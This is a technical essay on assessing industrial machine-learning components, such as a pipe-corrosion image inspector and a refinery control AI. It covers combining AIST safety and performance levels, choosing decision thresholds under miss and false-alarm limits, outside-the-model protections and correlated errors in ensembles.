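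The list of cases matters even more than the counts. In the example, a pedestrian on the road of a highway counts as a combination that can't happen in real life, and developers may exclude such images as probable labelling errors. The sample contains about two of them. Some may well be errors, but a person on a highway after a breakdown is the kind of rare, dangerous case that coverage is meant to include. In its general guideline, AIST separates impossible situations, such as summer snow in Tokyo, from rare ones that a system must handle, such as snow there in spring. The driving example shows how easily a team can mistake a rare case for an impossible one, and a higher internal level doesn't remove that risk.

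### Why take the higher level?

If each level includes the work of the levels below it, building to the higher level meets both requirements. Suppose a contract puts a component at AIPL 2, which by itself calls for level 2. It would be strange if adding a mild safety requirement let the supplier do less.

When developers take the maximum of the two levels, a second requirement can add work but never remove any. Other ways of combining the levels can remove work. If developers took the average, for example, a component at AISL 1 and AIPL 1 would go from level 3 to level 2, and they could skip the tests of the whole system in risky cases because the plant's productivity target was modest.

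Building one component to two levels would also be difficult because the same photographs, labels and model parameters produce both the misses and the false alarms. A team can't label the photographs carefully for only one kind of error.

Safety engineers have a similar rule for conventional software. Under IEC 61508, when one piece of software carries out safety functions with different SILs, developers treat all of it as having the highest SIL unless they can show that the functions are adequately independent. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes the same approach to software with different integrity levels, including parts with no safety role. The rule is needed because a fault in a minor function can overwrite memory that a critical function needs, or take up its processing time.

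The precedent supports only half of the guidelines' rule. In both standards, a demanding safety function raises the level of everything that shares its software. Neither standard has a commercial target that raises the level of a safety function, as happens with the pipe inspector at AISL 0.1 and AIPL 2. The argument for that half of the rule is simpler, namely that the plant must meet both requirements.

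The standards also let developers set levels separately for conventional functions if they show that one function can't disturb the other. This option isn't available for a single trained model like the pipe inspector, which gives one output per photograph and so has no functions to separate. But a plant operator who wants to detect dangerous abnormalities and also rank routine maintenance jobs could build two components and set levels for each, provided that errors in the ranking can't affect the alarms.

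### What the rule leaves undecided

Like an AISL, an internal level governs how carefully a team works and doesn't set an error rate. Two suppliers could build the same model to level 2, and one could then run it at setting A and the other at setting B. The rule gives no reason to prefer either setting. When both requirements matter, AIST asks developers to find an "optimal middle ground" but doesn't explain how.

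The requirements for correctness make the team choose its measures and pass marks before validation, so it cannot pick whichever target the finished model happens to meet. Someone still has to choose a threshold that meets those marks.

The council's wording can make an internal level sound like a guarantee of results. The council writes that a team that has addressed all the level 2 requirements can explain that AISL 0.2 or AIPL 2 "is ensured". A few lines later, it sets three conditions for showing that a component is reliable: other systems and people suitably limit what the component has to achieve, the development process is sound, and sufficient testing shows that the component performs as required. The internal levels deal mainly with the development process, so a supplier's completed level 2 checklist does not prove a low miss rate without the testing.

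### Are the two scales comparable?

The conversion assigns AISL 0.2 and AIPL 2 the same internal level. An AISL depends on possible harm and on people's ability to prevent it, while an AIPL depends mostly on how firmly someone has promised a result. Sales forecasts promised to a shop by contract can therefore require the same internal level as a component that could contribute to a serious injury.

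AIPL 2 can mean either a mandatory target or a demanding best-effort one. AIST assigns it to any mandatory target, however easy, so contracts for 60% and 99% accuracy both qualify. The council thought this impractical for plants and therefore added demanding best-effort targets, which makes the level more sensible there. In one of the council's practical examples, the oil company ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks used AIPL 2 with a best-effort target for a system that recommends operating settings.

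Neither guideline gives data showing that AISL 0.2 and AIPL 2 deserve equal effort. A poor match between the scales can waste a supplier's time, but it doesn't weaken the safety requirement, because no component falls below the level that its own AISL requires. For example, if AIPL 2 should convert to level 1, only two of the twelve pairs would change. AISL 0 with AIPL 2 and AISL 0.1 with AIPL 2 would both drop from level 2 to level 1.

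### Extra cost and perverse incentives

The waste can be considerable. At level 2, the contract for the pipe inspector's false alarms adds requirements that have little to do with false alarms, such as protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model. If only authorised staff can supply photographs, few plants would want to pay for that protection to save some inspections. Some of this work can even harm performance, since training a model to resist adversarial examples often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

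A team can limit the burden by documenting why a requirement doesn't apply, as it could reasonably do for adversarial examples in a closed plant. It can also choose its own methods, because the council sets the requirements at each level but not how to meet them.

A more precise rule would set a separate level for each internal quality. A strict limit on false alarms is a good reason for level 2 work on correctness and maintainability, but a weaker one for level 2 work on stability. AIST already does something similar for fairness, its third external quality, where a given fairness level requires a higher level for coverage and maintainability than for the other internal qualities. However, a plant and its supplier would have to negotiate nine levels instead of one, and a supplier short of time could argue each of them down. A single level with documented exceptions is probably the better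 default for a plant with little experience of machine learning.

The rule also gives suppliers a reason to avoid firm promises. In the pipe example, replacing a guarantee of 10% with an aim of 10% lowers the component from level 2 to level 1 without changing what the plant needs. Under the council's version, the plant can object that the target is demanding enough for AIPL 2 anyway. But the council sets no figure for "demanding", so the two companies also have to agree on one.

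### Experience of use

Most of the detailed demonstrations come from AIST. Its 2022 reference guide covers five systems, which AIST describes as "fictional and experimental", and works through the internal qualities for four of them.

The driving example also shows how much the build requirements depend on the levels entered into the rule. Its main table lists the camera module at AISL 4 and AIPL 2. According to a footnote, an AISL below 1 would be more appropriate, since other parts of the car must provide most of the safety. With AISL 4, developers would have to meet requirements beyond level 3, which AIST has not finished writing. With AISL 0.2 or 0.1, they would build to level 2, and at 0.1 only the performance target would require it. The team apparently gave the component the whole car's level, and no method of combining the levels could correct that mistake.

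The conference paper *Safety quality management methods in the development of AI modules* presents assessment sheets based on AIST's guideline. According to its abstract, the sheets help customers and suppliers share evidence of the quality achieved, clarify the conditions of an order and identify problems. These benefits are plausible, especially where a contract can change the level, but the abstract gives no measurements.

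The council's practical examples are closer to ordinary use because they record assessments by companies, including the one by ENEOS and Preferred Networks. Such records can show that a team can follow the procedure. Judging whether the higher level is worthwhile would take different evidence, such as a comparison of misses, false alarms and development hours for similar components built to levels 1 and 2.

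## How is the decision threshold chosen when both targets apply?

Once the pipe inspector is built, the plant has to choose a decision threshold for it. Suppose that, for a round of 10,000 images, the plant allows at most 5 misses among the 100 pipes that need inspection and at most 1,500 inspections. Setting A needs 179 inspections but has 20 misses, so it fails. Setting B needs 1,088 inspections and has 2 misses, so it meets both limits.

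A real model has many more than two possible thresholds, and several or none of them may meet both targets. The plant can assign a cost to each kind of error and minimise the total, or it can set a limit on misses and minimise false alarms within that limit. It can also list the best available thresholds and let the responsible people choose.

### Putting a price on each error

Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. If an image has a probability p of showing a pipe that needs inspection, clearing it costs p × C_miss on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper whenever p is above this threshold:

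t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The plant should then flag an image even if the pipe is 99.8% likely to be sound. If both errors are equally bad, t is 50%, which also gives the highest accuracy.

Moving from A to B pays if t is below about 2%, the share of B's extra flags that are correct. This matches the earlier break-even price of 49.5 false alarms per miss. Similar sums for flagging nothing and flagging everything give the cheapest of the four systems at any price:

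| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest system |
|---|---|
| Under 1.2 | Flag nothing |
| 1.2 to 49.5 | Setting A |
| 49.5 to 4,455 | Setting B |
| Over 4,455 | Flag everything |

The ranges are wide, so a rough price is often good enough. They would be narrower if the plant compared more thresholds.

The formula works only with calibrated probabilities. If the developers had trained the model on 99 copies of each dangerous image, the 0.1% threshold would flag every image with a true probability above about 0.001%, which could be nearly all of them. A model calibrated at a plant where 1% of pipes need inspection will also give the wrong probabilities at a plant where 5% need it.

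Putting a price on errors works well when they cost only money and happen often enough for the average to be informative. It is a poor fit for injuries, because people disagree about the price and because higher inspection costs would justify more misses.

### Prices taken from the worst scenarios

The cost of an error can vary widely from one error to the next. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, study a company that sells software for reading mammograms. They assume that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, but a claim can be very expensive. They simulate 1,000 scenarios with different costs and look for the threshold with the lowest CVaR, here the average loss over the worst 5% of scenarios. Each scenario covers a whole year's work, so flagging every patient would be expensive even in the worst scenarios.

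The best threshold has the same form as before, but with the costs averaged over only the worst scenarios. In the simulated screening programme, a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm on average but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios, so the threshold falls from about 9% to 1.2%.

The table shows the results for screening, where 0.8% of women have cancer, and for diagnosis of women with symptoms or suspicious findings, where 15% do.

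| Goal | Screening: flagged | Screening: cancers found | Diagnosis: flagged | Diagnosis: cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.01% | about 1% | 11.9% | 61% |
| Lowest average cost | 0.8% | 16% | 36.8% | 86% |
| Lowest cost in the worst scenarios | 15.9% | 67% | 71.0% | 98% |

These figures come from assumed costs and mathematical curves for the model's error rates, not from real mammograms, but they show how badly pricing can go wrong. In screening, the company's average cost is lowest when its software misses 84% of cancers, because the costs include follow-up examinations and paid claims but not the harm to patients who never claim. If the company uses the worst scenarios instead of the average, the software misses fewer cancers, but still a third of them.

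Setting the threshold from losses in the tail, meaning the worst scenarios, doesn't always lower it. If the loss from a miss is the same multiple of the loss from a false alarm in every scenario, the tail and the average give the same threshold, however severe the worst scenarios are. A smaller, more extreme tail can even raise the threshold, if misses were the dominant loss in the scenarios it leaves out.

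Using the tail threshold can also lose a company money. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that insurers require it as a condition of cover. For a screening company that had been minimising its average cost, they calculate that such a policy would be worth −4.2% of its tail risk, because the extra follow-up examinations cost more than the company gains. For a diagnostic company that had been maximising accuracy, the policy would be worth 105% of its tail risk. Tail prices make most sense for a company that one very bad year could ruin. They protect the people at risk only to the extent that the company pays for the harm.

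### Putting a ceiling on misses

Neyman-Pearson classification, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, does without prices. The plant sets a ceiling α on the miss rate and solves this problem:

minimise the false-positive rate, subject to: miss rate ≤ α

If the plant knew exactly how images of dangerous and sound pipes were distributed, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the best decision rule. As *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains, this rule compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold. For pipes, the ratio measures how much more likely an image is if the pipe is dangerous than if it is sound. The plant doesn't need to know how common dangerous pipes are to use this rule.

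In practice, the plant has only a sample, and raising the threshold until the miss rate in that sample reaches 5% may still leave the true rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

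Their algorithm allows for bad luck in the sample. For the pipe inspector, it works like this:

1. Hold out some of the images of pipes that need inspection, and train the model on the rest of the data.
2. Score the n held-out images and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Treat each score as a possible threshold and count k, the number of held-out images below it. These are the misses.
4. Calculate the probability of k or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly α:

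 P = sum over j from 0 to k of { C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ }

5. Choose the highest threshold for which P is at most δ, the chance of failure that the plant accepts.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n. The true miss rate is then at or below the ceiling with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever kind of model produced the scores. With a poor model, keeping this guarantee means more false alarms.

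The most cautious candidate threshold is the lowest score among the held-out dangerous images, which misses none of them. P is then (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 5% ceiling at 95% confidence, P is 5.1% with 58 images and 4.8% with 59, so the plant needs at least 59. If 1% of its photographs show dangerous pipes, it has to label about 5,900 photographs to find that many.

With fewer cases, the guarantee is out of reach for this method because, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, no other candidate can succeed where the most cautious one fails. The plant then has to accept a higher ceiling or less confidence. With 40 cases, for example, the lowest ceiling it can guarantee at 95% confidence is 7.2%. A 10% ceiling at 95% confidence needs 29 cases, and a 5% ceiling at 90% confidence needs 45. (Tong and colleagues print these last two figures the wrong way round.)

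Setting B does worse on this test than its two misses suggest. If the example's 100 dangerous pipes are all held-out cases, two misses give a P of 11.8%, so the plant can be only 88% confident that B's true miss rate is at most 5%. One miss gives a P of 3.7%, so the algorithm would choose a slightly lower threshold than B's, with one miss and more inspections.

The algorithm is still in use, for instance in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its guarantee assumes that future dangerous pipes come from the same population as the held-out ones. If the plant photographed its held-out pipes in summer, the guarantee does not cover pipes photographed in snow. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* extends the approach to data that change between training and use.

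### Which requirement gets the ceiling?

A more basic weakness of a ceiling on misses is that reducing misses below the ceiling doesn't count in a setting's favor. Suppose a setting C, between A and B, has 5 misses and needs 800 inspections. If the plant goes by the observed counts, it will choose C over B under this method, because C meets the ceiling with fewer false alarms. But B finds three more dangerous pipes with 288 more inspections. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, C's errors are equivalent to 5,705 false alarms and B's to 2,990.

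The Liaison Council's requirements for the pipe inspector limit false alarms but not misses. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers* describes medical uses of both kinds of limit, which involve the same mathematics with the labels swapped. Doctors who want to rule out low-risk patients limit misses and minimise unnecessary procedures, while doctors who want to select high-risk patients for treatment limit false alarms and find as many of those patients as they can.

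The choice still matters to the plant. Under the council's version, with a limit of 1,500 inspections, the plant would set the threshold below B's and use the remaining 412 inspections to look for the last two pipes. But if it could afford only 179 inspections, it would have to accept A's 20 misses, so a limit on false alarms alone can't keep people safe.

It seems best to limit both misses and inspections, then use any spare inspections to reduce misses further. The limit on misses should come from the hazard assessment, and the limit on inspections from what the crew can do. This method suits a plant where a miss can injure someone and nobody can agree on a price for a miss. It treats all misses alike, so a plant whose pipes carry both flammable gas and cooling water needs a separate limit on misses for the gas.

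### Guarantees for several limits at once

Statisticians have developed more general methods, often called distribution-free risk control. These methods do not require the data to follow a particular distribution, but they do require future cases to resemble the calibration data, the cases used to set the threshold.

Conformal risk control works for any loss that has a maximum, B, and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. According to the version in *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), a team chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies this condition on n calibration cases:

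average loss ≤ α − (B − α)/n

For misses, B is 1. With 100 dangerous cases and a ceiling of 5%, the right-hand side is 4.05%, so the threshold may miss four of them. The Neyman-Pearson algorithm allows only one miss, because its guarantee is stronger. Conformal risk control keeps the miss rate within 5% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the miss rate at one plant can easily be higher. The next table gives the probability that it exceeds 5%, if the scores have no ties.

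| Rule | Misses allowed among 100 dangerous cases | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate of at most 5% | 5 | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 44% |
| Neyman-Pearson algorithm at 95% confidence | 1 | 3.7% |

A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems might accept a guarantee on average. A single refinery should want the stronger one.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles several limits together by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that it breaks at least one of them. The method calculates a p-value for each limit, which is an upper bound on the chance of seeing such a good result if the setting broke that limit, and uses the largest. For B, the p-value is 0.118 for misses and practically zero for inspections, so B fails at 95% confidence. It fails because there are too few dangerous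 cases, and would pass with 4 misses among 200 such cases.

Testing many settings raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance among all the settings, which makes each test very strict. Alternatively, a team can use the full 5% for each test if it tests the settings in a fixed order, most promising first, and stops at the first failure. There is then a 95% probability that all the settings that pass are within the limits, so the team can use the same data to choose among them. If none passes, the method returns no setting.

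A fixed order for testing thresholds is harder to find with two opposing limits, because the safest threshold for misses flags every pipe and breaks the inspection limit. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) therefore split the calibration data, using one part to find and order promising settings and the other to test them. They used the method to make language models run faster without losing too much accuracy.

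*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets a provider rank several limits by priority. In its simplest example, a language model declines to answer when a safety score is too poor and tries again when its output lacks diversity. Each of these actions has a drawback for the provider and a budget. The algorithm sets the safety threshold first, as strictly as its budget allows, and then the diversity threshold. This is close to the council's version, since the budget limits how often the system steps in. *MultiRisk*'s guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, applies on average.

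The performance measure affects which method a team can use. Raising the threshold never reduces misses, but it can raise or lower the share of alarms that are false. Because of this, a plant with a limit on precision can't use standard conformal risk control directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares three alternatives: a generalised version of conformal risk control, a version that replaces the loss with a cautious upper bound, and *Learn then Test*.

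### Listing the settings that no other setting beats

One setting beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting beats form the Pareto set. In this table, D comes from a second model that the plant is considering.

| Setting | Misses | Inspections | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 179 | None |
| C | 5 | 800 | None |
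| B | 2 | 1,088 | None |
| D | 4 | 1,296 | B |

D meets both of the plant's limits, but B is better because it has fewer misses and needs fewer inspections. The list doesn't help the plant choose between A, B and C. For a single model with a single threshold, it rules out almost no options, since every change of threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. It becomes useful when the plant compares several models or adjusts several thresholds.

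A list is most useful when the plant has trial results but hasn't yet settled on its figures. It shows how many inspections each reduction in misses would take. Moving from A to C takes about 41 inspections for each extra pipe found, and moving from C to B takes 96.

The same information can show that a target is unrealistic. Tong and colleagues applied their method to predicting state-led mass killings, using a dataset of 6,365 records with only 60 onsets. They plotted the false-alarm rates achievable under different ceilings on the rate of missed onsets. For users who want a false-alarm rate of at most 40%, they suggest a ceiling of about 20%, at 90% confidence.

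The people choosing may give too much weight to avoiding inspections, because everybody at the plant notices 900 extra inspections but nobody sees the extra misses until a pipe leaks. The plant should therefore set its limit on misses before anyone picks from the list. It should also check the chosen setting on new data, because a setting can look unbeaten through luck, especially when the difference is two or three misses.

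### When no setting meets both limits

Now suppose the maintenance crew can do only 500 inspections per round, and the ceiling is still 5 misses. A has too many misses, while B and C need too many inspections. The plant should first try the thresholds between A and C. Suppose the best of them gives 9 misses at 500 inspections.

Switching at random between two thresholds would not help either. *Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* notes that a classifier can reach any pair of error rates within the convex hull of its ROC points, which includes the straight line between any two of them. But switching between A and C to average 500 inspections would give about 12 misses, which is worse than 9. This model therefore cannot meet both limits, however the threshold is chosen. The plant needs a better model, a different target or a different system.

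The model with the sharper camera could be a better choice. It had 1 miss and 400 false alarms and needs 499 inspections, so it meets both limits. One miss in 100 is also low enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. However, 499 is so close to the inspection limit that nearly half of future rounds would probably exceed it.

The plant can raise the inspection limit to 800 by paying for a larger crew, and then use C. It should raise the ceiling to 9 misses only if a new look at the hazard shows that 9 are acceptable, for instance because the pipes now carry something less dangerous, and not because the model failed to meet the old ceiling.

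One way to change the system is to have the model decide fewer cases. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), one threshold selects the cases that the model handles and a second controls the errors among them. The plant could send the remaining images to an engineer. The method skips any selection that leaves too few cases to calibrate the second threshold, so a plant with 100 dangerous images has a limited choice of selections.

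The plant could instead keep setting B and have an engineer look at the 1,088 flagged photographs before anyone puts up scaffolding. If the engineer correctly clears 60% of the 990 false alarms, 396 remain. Adding the 98 correct flags gives 494 visits, which is within the limit. But the engineer can wrongly dismiss at most 3 of those 98 flags, because B has already missed 2 pipes.

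## How much of the risk can be handled outside the model?

When an engineer screens setting B's flagged photographs before anyone puts up scaffolding, the plant gets a better result from the same model. The Liaison Council bases its approach to risk avoidance on changes like this.

### The case against demanding 100% accuracy

The council tells plant owners who ask for 100% accuracy that safety is a property of the whole plant. A wrong output harms someone only if the plant acts on it and nothing else stops the consequences, so a plant can be safe even if its model is sometimes wrong. If a model only helps schedule maintenance months ahead, the council considers it accurate enough when it improves the schedule.

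The council also advises against writing "zero errors" into the external quality, even when the people running a plant feel they have no room for error. It prefers a realistic requirement, such as minimising the rate of false negatives.

This argument justifies lower demands on the model only if something outside the model handles the remaining risk. In the pipe-image use case, nothing does, so the plant misses every pipe that the model misses. Dropping the demand for 100% accuracy doesn't make a 2% miss rate acceptable there.

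### Tracing a wrong output

The council describes three kinds of protection outside the model:

| Protection | What it does | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | A person accepts or rejects the output before the plant acts on it | Errors that the person doesn't see or recognise |
| External safety mechanism | Conventional hardware or software limits or overrides the output | Wrong outputs that are within its limits |
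| Independent safety system | Brings the equipment to a safe state whatever the output was | Losses caused by the shutdown itself |

Suppose a model recommends the temperature for a furnace that heats crude oil. The temperature is normally between 340 and 370 °C, and the furnace's tubes are at risk above 400 °C. One day a faulty sensor leads the model to recommend 420 °C.

The operator may notice that the figure is far too high and reject it. If the operator accepts it, an external safety mechanism replaces any value above 370 °C with 370 °C. If the mechanism fails too, the furnace heats up until an interlock cuts the fuel at 390 °C. The tubes survive, but the plant loses several hours of production.

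On another day, the model recommends 365 °C when 350 °C would be best. The mechanism allows this setting and the interlock does not trip. Unless the operator notices, the plant wastes fuel or makes a poorer product. The protections outside the model can therefore handle most of the risk avoidance for this furnace, but its performance still depends on the model.

Suppose the model recommends a dangerous temperature ten times a year, the mechanism fails to stop one in 100 of these, and the interlock fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent and we leave the operator out of the calculation, the tubes overheat about once in 1,000 years. To get the same result without the interlock, the developers would have to cut dangerous recommendations from ten a year to one every ten years.

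The calculation underestimates the risk if the protections share a weakness. If the mechanism and the interlock run on the same computer, and that computer is frozen in one in 1,000 of these cases, the tubes overheat about once in 90 years. In the council's diagram of the three protections, the model, the external mechanism and the independent system each have their own input and processing. A plant can multiply their failure rates only if they are separated in this way.

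### Where other protection removes the requirement

The council's clearest example of protection outside the model is equipment deterioration diagnosis, where a model looks for trends that will become apparent in weeks or months. One plant owner's vibration sensors on an agitator, a machine that mixes the contents of a tank, gave several weeks' warning of a failure. Using machine learning, the company found that the vibrations of the bearings and the reduction gear normally follow a pattern, and that the readings departed from it about four months before a failure.

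The extra warning gives the owner time to order parts and plan the work. A separate system still detects impending failures, so the council's use case has no risk-avoidance requirement and needs no AISL assessment. The remaining requirements are for performance. The model has to keep its classification errors within a certain level and give its warning before a set time.

According to the council, a wrong prediction leaves such a plant no less safe than it was before it had the model. This is true if the plant keeps its old maintenance routine, but its operators may want the model so that they can change that routine. Suppose the separate safety system fails to catch one dangerous fault in 100. If the old routine lets one such fault develop every ten years, the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the operators start replacing parts later because of the model's predictions,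 and one fault now develops every year, the plant has an accident about once in 100 years, even though the safety system works as well as before.

The council warns that its conclusion applies only under the assumptions of the use case. A plant that plans to lengthen its maintenance intervals should check how often the safety system will then have to act.

### Where limits bound the harm

Some models recommend operating settings, and a bad recommendation can damage equipment directly. For these models, the council keeps the risk-avoidance requirement but simplifies it to a rule that the settings must stay within the range the equipment's safety specifications allow. The performance requirement is to raise production by a certain percentage or reach steady operation sooner after a change.

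This division suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Developers usually train such a model on a simulator, because measurements from the real plant rarely cover operation near the limits. Nobody can be sure that the model will behave as well in the plant, but a conventional program can enforce the limits without having to work out the best setting. If the limits are reliable and the plant has an emergency shutdown system, the council expects the SIL assessment to assign no SIL to the model, which leaves an AISL between 0 and 0.2.

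Limits can be hard to set when settings interact. The council describes a system by the engineering company Chiyoda for refineries that switch from one crude oil to another. An experienced operator makes the switch about once every three days, continuously adjusting more than ten settings for about half a day, and a mistake can damage equipment. A separate limit on each setting may not prevent damage, because a temperature and a pressure that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Even ten settings can be placed at their upper or lower limits in 1,024 ways. Engineers therefore also need limits on combinations of settings, and perhaps on how fast a setting can change.

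Better control can also reduce the safety margin. In announcing results from an AI system on a butadiene extraction unit, ENEOS (2023) explained that steadier control allows the unit to run closer to its constraints. That can make the unit more profitable, but a smaller disturbance can then push it to a limit, so the other protections may have to act more often.

### Protecting against a missed pipe

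The pipe inspector is harder to make safe from outside the model because its dangerous output is an instruction to do nothing. Limiting the output won't help, and an interlock can't stop corrosion. Photographing the pipes again next year won't help much either, since the same model will probably clear the same corroded pipe.

The plant could instead have an engineer visit every pipe once in five years, whatever the model's output. That adds about 2,000 visits a year to setting B's 1,088. About 218 visits would overlap because the model had already flagged those pipes, so the total is about 2,870, still 71% fewer than visiting all 10,000. A missed pipe would then stay in service for at most five years before an inspection. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the pipes corrode. Gas detectors and shut-off valves could also limit the harm from a leak, though they wouldn't prevent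 the leak itself.

### What companies have reported

The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) covers seven industrial cases. These four show different ways of dividing the work:

| Companies | What the model does | Protection outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa | Estimates the thickness of pipe walls | An engineer decides whether to measure the wall |
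| Yokogawa | Detects deteriorating catalysts | An engineer decides whether to inspect or replace them |
| Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC | Grades corrosion where pipes touch their supporting beams | An engineer checks the images graded as corroded, and patrols continue |
| Chiyoda and Seibu Oil | Detects early signs of abnormality | An operator decides what to do, with separate alarm and shutdown systems |

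The companies describe their error limits only in general terms, such as "within certain limits", and give no figures for the benefits. The cases are therefore evidence of how companies design these systems, but not of how many accidents or inspections the systems prevent.

Yokogawa set no risk-avoidance requirement for the catalyst model, which is meant to help plan and shorten shutdowns. For pipe walls, it limits overestimates of thickness, which are the dangerous errors. A second model predicts the thickness 30 days ahead from the first model's estimate, so an overestimate by the first can carry over into the forecast. The council has no special rule for linked models and assesses each one individually, which leaves the plant to test the two together.

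Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC keep their ordinary patrols, which can find corrosion that the model has graded "no problem". According to the council's summary, the human-involvement category would change if nobody confirmed those grades. Chiyoda and Seibu Oil, however, list a reduction in operator patrols as one of the benefits of their system. A plant that has relied on patrols to notice leaks should count that reduction as a loss of protection.

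ENEOS and Preferred Networks, whose performance target was at AIPL 2, described a system that presents settings to keep production and energy efficiency above a certain level. By July 2023, ENEOS had gone further, with a system on its butadiene unit that monitored 13 key factors and operated nine valves at once. In January 2024, the two companies began continuous autonomous operation of a crude oil distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024). That system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation and as more economical, stable and efficient than under manual control.

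Yokogawa has made a similar move, from AI that suggests values to AI that controls equipment. In 2021, the council described the company's AI for a butadiene plant as a reference system, with people deciding whether to use the values it suggested. TimesTech's *Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Officially Adopted* reports that ENEOS Materials, formerly a JSR business, later adopted Yokogawa's AI after it controlled a distillation column for almost a year. The companies claim in Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted* that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

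These are the companies' own figures, and they measure performance. A plant assessing risk avoidance would want to know how often the AI reached a limit, how often an operator took over and how often a safety system shut the unit down.

Moving a system from advice to direct control also puts it in the strictest column of the AISL table. If companies expect to reduce human involvement later, the council advises them to consider the change in advance.

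### Adding more models

A plant could also try to protect itself against one model's errors by adding more models and combining their votes. Let p be the probability that a model misses a dangerous pipe and q the probability that it flags a sound one. Suppose two models make independent errors and the plant inspects a pipe when either flags it. The plant then misses a dangerous pipe only if both models miss it, which has probability p². But either model can cause a false alarm, so the probability of inspecting a sound pipe rises to almost 2q.

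Requiring both models to agree reverses the effect. With three models and a majority vote, the system makes an error only when at least two models are wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the error probabilities are about 3p² and 3q².

The table applies these rules to setting B, where p is 2% and q is 10%. The last two columns show exact expected misses and false alarms for a round of 10,000 images, first with independent errors and then with half of each model's errors shared by all the models.

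| Inspect the pipe if | Miss | False alarm | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only model flags it | p | q | 2 and 990 | 2 and 990 |
| Either of two models flags it | p² | 2q | 0.04 and 1,881 | 1.01 and 1,459 |
| Both of two models flag it | 2p | q² | 3.96 and 99 | 2.99 and 521 |
| At least two of three models flag it | 3p² | 3q² | 0.12 and 277 | 1.03 and 570 |

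Inspecting a pipe when either model flags it cuts misses by a factor of 50 if the models' errors are independent, but only by a factor of 2 if half of the errors are shared. Adding a fourth or fifth model then wouldn't help much, because they would all still miss about one dangerous pipe in 100.

Models trained on similar data share errors for several reasons. If the inspectors who labelled the photographs overlooked corrosion under fresh paint, every model learns to overlook it. If the training photographs show no snow, no model has learned to handle it. And if the models are all given the same blurred photograph, they all lack the same detail.

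Errors can be correlated even without an identical flaw in the models, because some pipes are simply harder to judge. Let θ be the probability that a model misses a particular pipe. The chance that two models both miss a randomly chosen dangerous pipe is:

average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Suppose 90 of the 100 dangerous pipes are easy and the models never miss them, while the other ten are under snow and each model misses them 20% of the time. Each model's average miss rate, p, is still 2%. But even if the models make independent errors on each pipe, 4% of the snowy pipes get past both models, which is 0.4% of all dangerous pipes, or ten times p².

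Conventional software has the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program, then ran a million tests on them. Several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

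Safety engineers have methods for redundant equipment that can fail together. ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2013), a technical report on calculating the reliability of safety systems, covers these common-cause failures. Engineers can estimate what fraction of valve or sensor failures are shared from records of past failures, but a plant with two new image models has no such records for them.

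The council's rule of assessing a voting group as one component still lets the plant test the group as a whole and use the miss rate it measures. In the table, a majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single model, even when half the errors are shared. However, the plant can't multiply two miss rates and claim 0.04%. To demonstrate that rate directly at 95% confidence, it would need about 7,500 photographs of dangerous pipes without a miss.

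The council treats a conventional system as an external safety mechanism if the plant has confirmed that the system is reliable. For the pipe inspector, a rule based on measured wall thickness would probably add more protection than a second image model, because paint and snow on the surface don't change the measurement.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A model can also abstain when it is unsure and leave the case to a person. Varshney calls this the reject option and compares it to a fuse or a boiler's safety valve, which keeps a system safe when normal operation fails.

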